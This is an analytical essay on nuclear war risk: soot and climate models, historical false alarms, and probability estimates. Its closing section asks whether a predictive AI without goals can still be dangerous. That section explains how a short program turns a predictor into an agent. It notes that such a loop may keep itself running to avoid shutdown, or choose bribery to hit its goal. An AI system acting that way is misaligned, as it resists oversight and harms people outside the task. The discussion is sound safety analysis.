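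Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that since the 1980s scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly expected severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross suspects that institutional interest plays a part, because if the smoke from a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests, a first strike makes little sense, and neither does some of the spending on weapons for it. The suspicion is reasonable, but the same argument could be made against scientists who expect severe cooling, since Robock campaigns openly against nuclear weapons. And Wagman's group worked at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory, yet its results allow for substantial cooling. Possible bias is a reason to ask for everyone's code, but it isn't evidence of how high smoke rises.

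The published dispute also covers only a hundred small weapons. A war between the United States and Russia might involve 4,000, each several times as powerful, and the Los Alamos result may or may not apply to fires on that scale.

### What the National Academies examined

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review that the US Congress requested in 2021. The committee traced the effects of nuclear war from detonation through fire, smoke, climate and ecosystems to society, and assessed what researchers know about each stage. Congress had left fallout out of the committee's remit. The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate the consequences of any particular war.

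The committee defined four wars for other researchers to model. The largest is a war between major powers that uses 2,000 warheads. The next uses 400, a regional war uses 150, and the smallest uses one. The committee assumed that a country would fire about half of its stockpile and hold the rest in reserve. Its largest war is less than half the size of the one behind the figure of 150 million tonnes of soot, in which every weapon also lands on an urban area. It is therefore reasonable to treat the 5.3 billion deaths as close to an upper bound for the soot effect alone, though the earlier result for 50 million tonnes suggests that halving the war would not halve the cooling.

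The committee considers the science of the climate response relatively robust. It found the greatest uncertainties in fire and emissions and, at the end of the chain, in food, ecosystems and human behaviour. Nobody has a good inventory of what modern cities contain that would burn. The city fires of the Second World War may be poor guides, since building materials and safety standards have changed. A blast wave can blow out flames, or it can leave smouldering rubble that starts a larger fire, and researchers do not know how well rubble burns. The uncertainty at each step carries into the next, so the total grows along the chain. The committee's main recommendation is that modellers run the same scenarios through many different models and compare the results, as climate scientists have long done for global warming.

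Critics found this too timid. In *Nuclear Winter Update*, Schiff complains that the committee never acknowledged that a war fought with today's weapons could trigger a climate catastrophe, although its predecessors in 1975 and 1985 had recognised the possibility. Schiff also objects to giving the nuclear weapons establishment a leading role in modelling smoke, because it works in secret. The second objection seems stronger. A committee can reasonably decline to take sides on the evidence it had, but comparing models helps little if outsiders can't inspect them.

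In 2027, a United Nations panel of 21 scientists will report to the General Assembly on the effects of nuclear war, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Their mandate covers effects from the first days after a war to the following decades, including radiological effects. Ross notes that this will be the UN's first such study since 1988. According to Schiff, Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted against creating the panel, China voted in favour, and the other nuclear-armed states abstained.

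### Catastrophic or existential?

To cause extinction, a war would have to kill practically everyone in every environment where people live, or leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. The worst case in Xia's table falls well short of that, leaving about 1.4 billion of 6.7 billion people with food, or about a billion after subtracting all the direct deaths. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) conclude in their research review, *Extinction of the human species*, that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

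A comparison with a real mass extinction supports this view. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago set much of the planet's vegetation on fire and put tens of billions of tonnes of soot into the air, orders of magnitude more than in any nuclear scenario. Light at the surface fell to well under 1 per cent of normal, too little for photosynthesis. In Coupe and colleagues' simulation of a nuclear war, light stays below 40 per cent of normal for three years. That would be disastrous for farming, but there would still be far more light than after the impact.

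Geography also makes human extinction less likely, because most of the likely targets are in the northern hemisphere and the cooling is weaker in the southern. Wilson, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, studied which hardy crops could feed New Zealand if all its foreign trade stopped. Humans are unlikely to die out in a country that can plan in that much detail, though large numbers of refugees might arrive.

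Survival would not guarantee recovery, but several things would make it more likely. Most of the soot would clear within about a decade, and a billion survivors would outnumber the world's population for most of history. They would still have books, tools and trained engineers, whereas the first farming societies had to work everything out for themselves.

Doubts that humanity would recover from a nuclear war rest largely on questions researchers have not yet studied. Survivors would lose supplies of fertiliser, fuel and medicines when they most needed them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins warn that a nuclear war would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats, so a pandemic or a second war might complete the destruction. Most climate simulations stop after 15 to 20 years, as Jehn notes, and there is little modern research on ecosystems, although one study projects a mass extinction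 of other species. Industrial civilisation has never collapsed worldwide, so there is no precedent to show whether it could be rebuilt.

Some writers have put numbers on the question anyway. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30. Both are considered judgements, since nobody can observe how often such things happen. An estimate like the nuclear one combines two quantities:

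P(existential catastrophe) = P(all-out war) × P(existential catastrophe given all-out war)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an all-out war this century is 10 per cent and that 1 such war in 100 would end in extinction or permanent collapse. The risk would then be 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's figure. If the second number were 10 per cent, the risk would be 1 in 100, and if it were 0.1 per cent, the risk would be 1 in 10,000. Research on soot and harvests does not establish that second number to within a factor of ten, so the estimate is useful mainly for showing which assumption matters most.

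The same 10 per cent chance of war supports a much firmer conclusion about global catastrophe. If Los Alamos is right, and right about large wars too, the all-out war in Xia's table would still kill about 360 million people directly, which makes 36 million expected deaths. If the Rutgers group is right, the expected toll is more than 500 million. The two estimates differ by a factor of about fifteen, but on either view the war itself would kill hundreds of millions if the combatants aimed thousands of weapons at cities. Neither side's results support a prediction of extinction, since even the Rutgers group's worst case leaves around a billion people alive. The remaining existential risk is that the survivors could never rebuild, which nobody has shown to be likely or been able to rule out.

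## How could a nuclear war start when nobody wants one?

The expected harm from nuclear weapons depends partly on the chance of war, which depends on how a war could start. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) distinguishes three ways. In a deliberate attack, leaders strike first, correctly understanding the situation. In an accidental or unauthorised launch, safeguards fail and a weapon is launched or explodes without the leaders' orders. In an inadvertent attack, leaders wrongly conclude that the other side has already fired, and launch what they believe is a counterattack.

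Human operators can cause a nuclear war without anyone intending it. People make every decision that leads to it, but the radar crew may only be following a procedure, and the president may only be trying to defend the country.

Specialists consider an inadvertent nuclear detonation about as likely as a deliberate one. Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). The median expert put the chance of an inadvertent detonation before 2030 at 1.3 per cent and of a deliberate one, excluding tests, at 1 per cent. The superforecasters thought a deliberate detonation more likely, at 0.5 per cent compared with 0.1 per cent for an inadvertent one.

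### Minutes to decide

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. Governments prepare for it because silos, airfields and command centres are in known places, and an incoming strike could destroy them before anyone gave the order to retaliate. But leaders may then have to act on an alarm that turns out to be false.

Leaders warned of a nuclear attack would have very little time to decide how to respond. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. American satellites that spot the heat of a launch could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), but an earlier system for detecting launches from submarines off the coast gave only three to seven minutes. Officers need some of that time to check the alarm and reach the president.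 AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for verifying a strike and choosing a response at 15 to 30 minutes, and at less than 10 minutes for new hypersonic weapons that steer around sensors.

In the American system Barrett and colleagues describe, officers hold a Missile Display Conference to look into a possible launch picked up by one type of sensor. If a second type also detects it, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they then have high confidence that the attack is real, they bring in the president and the defence secretary through a Missile Attack Conference. The figures Barrett and colleagues use for 1977 to 1983 total about 1,000 Missile Display Conferences and six Threat Assessment Conferences. One Threat Assessment Conference, in March 1980, followed a Soviet launch from the Kurile Islands. Such launches were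 not unusual, but Odom (1980) told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's projected path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

Barrett and colleagues assume that in quiet times, Russia and the United States would act on a warning only if both satellites and radar detected an attack. In a crisis, they assume, both countries would act on a warning from either system, because waiting for the other would use up minutes. Outsiders cannot confirm this, and the governments may be keeping their policies vague on purpose to complicate each other's planning.

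### Misread signals, 1962 to 1995

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board. He said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, then calmed down after consulting the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff.

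Arkhipov gave a different account in a 1997 talk, which the National Security Archive (2022) published in English. He said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced at night with exhausted batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on and cannon firing, and Savitsky could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said only that a commander in that position could have dived and used the submarine's weapons, and he did not mention any part he played in preventing it. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, later said that Savitsky did order a dive and call for the nuclear torpedo. According to Ketov, a signalling officer was blocking the stairway, and during the delay Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking.

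Ketov and Orlov did not witness the exchange on the tower. According to Peace News, Orlov and two other officers place the order to prepare the torpedo earlier, while the submarine was still submerged. In other accounts, Savitsky never came close to firing. There is little dispute that a few exhausted officers had to work out from noise and lights whether a world war had started.

The next two cases began in computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to a posting by the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile force. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would run a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Staff at the warning centre contacted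 the radar sites, which had detected no attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, tensions were low enough for some scepticism from the start.

Software for simulating an attack had somehow got from a test into the live warning display. Press reports gave a less complete account, blaming a staff member who had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

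On 3 June 1980 a NORAD computer garbled its routine messages. These normally reported that 000 missiles had been launched, but some of the zeros turned into twos, so headquarters received reports of 2 submarine missiles and then 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Officers called off the alert because satellites and radar showed nothing unusual. Three days later the fault returned and some crews started their engines again. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, though the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

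Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that during one of these alarms William Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date seems likelier, since 2,200 looks like the result of the June fault, which turned zeros into twos.

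On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received satellite warnings. The computer reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. In later interviews he explained that a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles, that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and that ground radar had not confirmed anything. He also said that at the time he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. Investigators found that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm. How much depended on Petrov remains unclear, because commanders further up would probably also have waited for radar confirmation.

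The last case happened when Russia and the United States were on good terms. On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to explode high up and blind the radars before a larger attack. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, and his briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch was switched on. Norway had told Russia about the rocket weeks before, but the message never reached the radar crews. After some minutes they saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, and some analysts suspect that his announcement made the episode sound more serious than it was.

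### How far to believe an alarm

Even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that a false alarm convincing enough to reach a leader comes once in ten years, that a real surprise attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, and that the system never misses one. Then

P(attack is real | alarm) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 0.01

About 99 in 100 alarms of a nuclear attack are false, so a leader who always launched on warning would almost certainly start a nuclear war by mistake before responding to a real attack.

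What an alarm shows also affects how likely it is to be real. If half of all false alarms show only a handful of missiles, but only 1 real attack in 100 would begin that way, the chance that such an alarm is real drops to about 1 in 5,000. Petrov reasoned in roughly this way.

If a crisis makes a real attack a hundred times more likely, raising the rate to 1 in 10 a year, and false alarms stay as common as before, an alarm has an even chance of being real. But a crisis also makes false alarms more common, because commanders accept weaker evidence. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the chance that an alarm is real would fall to 9 per cent. Leaders can't look up either rate, so they have to guess the other government's intentions, and in a crisis they are likely to guess the worst.

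In Barrett and colleagues' model, Russia and the United States are in crisis less than 0.2 per cent of the time, but those crises account for about half of the average risk of inadvertent war.

### The fear of striking second

Leaders who don't want a war may still attack if they think that one is coming anyway and that the side that fires first will suffer less. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

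Suppose a government expects to lose 100 million people if the enemy strikes first, 40 million if the government strikes first and the enemy retaliates with its remaining weapons, and nobody if neither side attacks. If *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to strike, the government loses 100*p* million people on average by waiting and 40 million by attacking, so attacking looks better once *p* is above 40 per cent. If the government can destroy more of the enemy's weapons, so that its own losses fall to 10 million, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation. Knowing that the government might be close to its threshold gives the enemy more reason to strike, which in turn gives the government more reason to strike.

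By October 1962, American forces had been rehearsing the invasion of an island ruled by a fictional dictator named Ortsac, which is Castro spelled backwards (Hellman, 2020, *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*). Fidel Castro became convinced that a real invasion was imminent and would turn nuclear. He urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to launch a preemptive strike on the United States, but Khrushchev did not. In 1983 it was probably the Soviets who feared an attack. A secret American intelligence review concluded in 1990 that the United States might inadvertently have placed relations "on a hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

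Launch on warning relieves some of this pressure, because a government that trusts its warning system does not need to strike first to save its missiles. It also makes every false alarm more dangerous. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes the choice of alert level as a balance between these two dangers, and which one is larger depends on probabilities that nobody knows. More states may now be facing that choice. According to SIPRI, China and India may now occasionally put a few warheads on missiles in peacetime.

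### Are such failures normal?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two features, interactive complexity and tight coupling. By his account, these alarms were more than bad luck with a tape or a chip. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see at the time, as when test software gets into a live display. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to stop and think. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complicated but its problems can usually wait a few days. Where both features are present, small faults combine and spread before anyone understands them.

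Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, were struck by how few serious accidents air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews have, although their work is dangerous, complicated and fast. According to their explanation, known as high-reliability theory, these organisations avoid accidents because leaders put safety first, provide backups for people and equipment, train constantly, let junior staff act on their own judgement, and learn from mistakes. On a carrier's flight deck, a low-ranking sailor can stop a landing.

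The two theories differ most clearly on backups. If each of two independent sensors gives a false signal on 1 day in 100, both will do so on the same day once in 10,000 days. But if a tenth of those false signals come from a cause the sensors share, such as a common computer, both will give one on the same day about once in 1,000 days. The second sensor still helps, but much less than its designers may have assumed.

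Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories on the American nuclear record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The record was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war, and none had happened. Sagan still found many dangerous incidents, several of which began with safety measures. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the intruder alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing the car's lights, to stop them.

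On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. They were running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook it for a missile. A similar confusion at NORAD in 1979 suggests that the organisation had learned little. Sagan thought that after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officials preferred to blame a wrong tape or a cheap chip rather than admit flaws in the design of the warning system. He argued that the same alarms might have had worse results during a Soviet missile test or a period of serious tension.

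Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fits the record better. That seems right about how the failures arose, since backups did cause trouble and organisations did fail to learn. The theory is less clearly right about how often such failures would end in war. Somebody caught every one of these errors, as high-reliability theorists would expect, and a theory that predicts an eventual disaster is hard to refute. In his column *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy, who supports land-based missiles, cites a Senate inquiry to argue that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 never nearly led to war.

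### Estimates of the probability

Several researchers have tried to estimate the chance of nuclear war. Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, began in 2008 with crises over Cuba alone. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) puts the rate of events that could start such a crisis at 6 per cent a year, and estimates that a third of them lead to a major crisis and that 10 to 50 per cent of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives a 0.2 to 1 per cent chance each year that a nuclear weapon is used. Hellman's range for full-scale war is lower, since first use might not spread, but it is a lower bound because it counts only one route to war.

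In 2020 Hellman preferred a simpler argument. A risk of 10 per cent a year must be too high, because the chance of getting through 60 years without a war would then be less than 1 in 500. A risk of 0.1 per cent seems too low, because present policies could then go on for about 1,000 years before a war, so that leaves about 1 per cent. The upper limit rests on evidence, but the lower one is mainly an intuition, which most of the roughly 1,000 people Hellman has informally asked share.

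Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the world before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to someone playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the world since to someone playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, the annual risk rises from about 1 per cent to about 17 per cent, and four years at the higher rate would carry about an even chance of disaster. Forecasters on another project, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, put the risk of full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, and thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely cause of escalation.

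Barrett and colleagues estimated only the risk of inadvertent war between Russia and the United States. They multiplied the rate of false alarms by the chance that each would reach the leaders and the chance that the leaders would then launch, drawing the uncertain values at random 10,000 times. No leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm, so they had to estimate the last chance without any launches to count. They began by treating every value between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely. Under that assumption, if leaders have faced four serious false alarms and never launched, the estimated chance that they will launch at the next is 1 in 6. This cautious treatment of thin evidence raises the estimated risk.

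The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to judge whether an alarm was real, and the model's median risk would fall by about two-thirds.

The most recent work relies on specialists' judgement. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) linked forecasts from two workshops in a network of causes. The estimated probability of a nuclear exchange rises from 1.1 to 3.4 per cent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region.

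| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war | About 1% a year (0.3–3%) |
| Barrett and colleagues | Inadvertent war, Russia and United States | Median 0.9% a year (0.02–7%) |
| The same, if leaders believe alarms only in a crisis | Inadvertent war, Russia and United States | Median 0.3% a year (0.001–5%) |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% in total, about 0.25% a year |
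| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% in total, about 0.05% a year |
| Hu and colleagues | Exchange between China and United States by 2030 | 1.3% in total |

These figures describe different events, so averaging them would be a mistake. Medians also hide much disagreement. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 specialists and forecasters judged how hypothetical crises that had already killed 25 people might escalate. In one scenario involving China, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude, from about 9 percent to about one in 10^21. Some thought an adversary might attack the United States for fear of losing its own weapons first, while others expected miscalculation or a lack of information to cause the escalation.

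### What eighty years without nuclear war can prove

A small yearly risk becomes a large one if it lasts. In an essay for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Hellman compares it to a glider pilot's manoeuvre that is 99.9 per cent safe. A pilot who performs it 100 times has roughly a 10 per cent chance of dying, and grows more confident each time it goes well. If the chance of war is *p* each year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

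1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the next 80 years. It also gives the chance, at each rate, that no nuclear war would have happened in the 81 years since 1945.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no war in the past 81 years | Chance of war in the next 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 44% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.8% |

The 81 years without a nuclear war are strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, but much weaker evidence about the range in which most estimates fall. Someone who began by thinking 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should now put about 68 per cent on the lower figure. That is a modest shift, given how different the futures implied by the two figures are. The real risk also varies from year to year, so a long quiet period is weak evidence about the next crisis.

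Counting near misses does little to supply the missing evidence. Baum and colleagues collected 60 historical incidents, including the two bombings of 1945 as a single case. If there had been 60 serious alarms in 80 years and none had led to war, the rule that Barrett and colleagues used would give each future alarm a 1 in 62 chance of leading to war. At the same rate of alarms, the yearly risk would be about 1.2 per cent. With 600 alarms, there would be ten times as many chances for war each year, but also more evidence that people handle alarms safely. The chance for each alarm would fall to 1 in 602, and the yearly risk would again be about 1.2 per cent.

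A better estimate would require knowing how close each incident came to war. B-59 alone would be evidence of a high risk if there was a 1 in 3 chance that Savitsky would fire the torpedo, but very weak evidence if the chance was 1 in 10,000. Historians who have examined the same incidents disagree about whether many came close or none did. Because of this disagreement, Baum and colleagues described 14 routes to nuclear war but declined to put a probability on any of them.

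## Does the nuclear case carry over to an AI that only predicts?

Estimates of the chance of nuclear war differ widely, but none of them depends on what the warheads want. That makes nuclear weapons a good test of a hopeful idea about AI, that a machine without goals would be safe. The argument against the idea is short:

1. Nuclear weapons have no goals.
2. Nuclear weapons pose a catastrophic risk.
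3. Therefore, a technology can lack goals and still pose a catastrophic risk.

The argument needs only one example, so it doesn't matter how unusual nuclear weapons are. Both premises look secure if "catastrophic" means hundreds of millions of deaths, but less secure if it means "existential".

Thermometers and calendars lack goals too, and nobody worries about them. To apply the argument to a predictor we need a further premise:

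4. A capable enough predictor would give some operator destructive power comparable to that of nuclear weapons, with restraints on its use that are no more reliable.
5. Therefore, such a predictor would pose a catastrophic risk even though it had no goals.

Whether the restraints would hold depends largely on institutions. The claim about destructive power is harder to settle from nuclear history, because someone who accepts that technologies without goals can be dangerous may still think a question-answering program is more like an encyclopedia than a bomb.

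LawZero already accepts the point that the nuclear example supports, that people can misuse a system without agency. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues made only a comparative claim, that understanding is "intrinsically safer than acting". Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the system "is designed to lack agency, but it could still be misused." In July Bengio and colleagues added that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". Their safety argument also does not cover hostile queries, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or interactions between several Predictors. The remaining disagreement is about how much risk is left.

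### Two ways to misuse a predictor

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a bad actor could misuse a Scientist AI. An operator could ask how to achieve a harmful goal, such as building a dangerous new weapon, and follow the answer. Or the operator could repeatedly ask the system what to do next and report the results of each action back to it, which would turn it into an agent.

Although the Predictor returns probabilities and not instructions, users could still get harmful answers by asking it to evaluate hypotheses, either their own or ones proposed by the design's generator. If a plan has five steps with ten options each, there are 100,000 possible plans, but fifty questions are enough to find the best one if the steps can be judged separately. A user could also ask what somebody else would do. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of asking what an expert chemist in the user's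 position would do to make LSD, and they propose blocking such questions.

Turning the Predictor into an agent takes only a short program. At each step the program lists some possible actions and asks how probable the operator's goal would be after each one. It takes the most promising action, adds the result to its record and starts again:

next action = the action *a* that maximises P(goal | record so far, do *a*)

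Suppose a company wants to win a contract. The Predictor gives a 20 per cent chance if the company does nothing, 30 per cent if it cuts its price and 35 per cent if it brings in a better-known partner. The program contacts the partner, records that the partner declined, and queries the Predictor again. The goal of winning appears only in the query, and the Predictor has no preference for that outcome.

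The loop as a whole can still behave in ways people fear from agents. For example, it can keep itself running, because an honest Predictor may report that switching the program off makes the goal less likely. Bengio and colleagues warn that converting the system into an agent without proper safeguards could cause humans to lose control. An operator who controls the code can leave out the harm check that LawZero would build in.

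### Whose goals does the combination have?

Fornasiere and colleagues start from decision theory, in which a rational agent is anything that acts as though it has beliefs and preferences and chooses actions that further its interests. An operator who acts on a predictor's answers fits that description. The predictor supplies many of the beliefs, and the operator supplies the preferences and the actions.

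Philosophers described combinations like this long before language models existed. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of the mind of a person with memory loss who relies on it constantly. Bruno Latour argued in 1994 that neither a gun nor the person holding it can alone explain what happens, because holding the gun changes what the person might do. One can accept that and still hold only the person responsible, since nobody can blame or punish a gun.

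A nuclear warhead only adds to a president's destructive power, but a predictive AI also gives its operator knowledge, possibly more than the operator can understand. With that knowledge, people might be able to carry out plans they could never have devised.

If the operator reads each answer before deciding what to do, the combination pursues the operator's goals, because the operator can reject a plan that involves fraud or deaths. In an automated loop, the goal is whatever the operator typed. If the company's program ranks plans only by the probability of winning the contract, and bribing an official offers the best odds, it will choose the bribe, though the managers might be horrified. AI researchers call this goal misspecification, and the scaffolding can reintroduce it even if the Predictor has no goals. The risk is still operator-driven, since somebody had to build the loop, but the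 harm may be one that no operator wanted, as in an inadvertent nuclear war.

### How much AI already helps people towards weapons

Nobody has finished a Scientist AI, so the evidence about destructive power comes from ordinary language models. Most of it concerns biological weapons. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that the organisation worries most about these weapons because engineered pandemics could be far more infectious and lethal than natural ones. A pathogen could also do as much damage as a nuclear arsenal with far less industry behind it, because it reproduces itself.

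On written tests, the best models now match or exceed experts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an expert group that Bengio chairs, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. During 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards biological weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to set off Google DeepMind's early warning for chemical and biological risk. Anthropic describes its decision as precautionary, so these steps show mainly that the companies could not rule out the danger, and are weaker evidence that the models could give such help.

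Results from experiments with people are more mixed. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models got about 17 per cent of computer-based biology tasks right, while those with only the internet got 5 per cent. On a difficult virology test, the group with models scored 28 per cent and the internet-only group 5 per cent. The exception was a long-form virology exercise, on which the two groups did about equally well.

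Laboratory work was harder to improve. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

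So few people finished that the trial could not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI reached more of the intermediate stages, though. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. A modest effect on each task can matter if a project needs all of them. If five steps succeed or fail independently, multiplying the chance of each by 1.4 multiplies the chance of completing all five by about 5, though that chance would still be small for most novices.

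One explanation for the trial's poor results had been that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only through practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) changed that interpretation by re-examining the transcripts and notebooks for one of the tasks. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded, or about 21 per cent. Only 29 of the 56 had used a plan that could have worked, which puts the success rate at the bench as high as 41 per cent. Much of the difficulty came from bad advice from the AI, and the paper reports that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes. The 41 per cent may overstate how well novices do at the bench, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, the 2025 null result is weak evidence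 of what current models could do for a novice.

There is also some evidence of attempts outside the laboratory trials. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse and conventional weapons development among the seven kinds of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* puts the number of biological cases at five. They involved research that could serve medicine or weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists got round the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, but Anthropic was not certain what they were trying to do. These cases show that people with relevant training want this help and will hide their reasons, but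 not that anyone came close to a weapon.

A predictor could plausibly give some operator power on the scale of nuclear weapons, but this is unproven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still hold novices back, and that experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes skilled people more efficient. A government with thousands of warheads would gain relatively little destructive power from a good predictor, while a small group with no weapons could gain a lot. 80,000 Hours thinks companies and powerful states are the most likely to control the most capable AI, though others might steal a model or use one with published weights.

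Samuel Martin is more worried about states. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* rates war as the biggest existential risk from human decisions about AI, partly because AI could speed up the invention of weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. Martin presents the ratings behind this as initial intuitions. 80,000 Hours points out that physicists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before Hiroshima. A predictor that could find the next such weapon would matter more than one that explained known weapons.

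Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a catastrophe could begin with a system working exactly as intended in the wrong hands, but they insist that anyone who predicts extinction must also explain why every attempt to intervene, adapt and survive would fail. The evidence on nuclear war also falls short of that standard.

### A bomb gives no advice

An AI that only predicts can help with almost any task and can supply a plan its operator lacks, whereas a warhead can only explode and its owner must already know what to do with it. That makes the AI more dangerous than a warhead in some hands, but also far more useful. The same system that helped someone design a pathogen could help others design a vaccine against it.

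The novices in the 2025 trial failed partly because the models confidently gave them wrong answers. LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to reduce such errors. Honesty protects users from being deceived by the AI, but it also makes the AI more useful to a poisoner.

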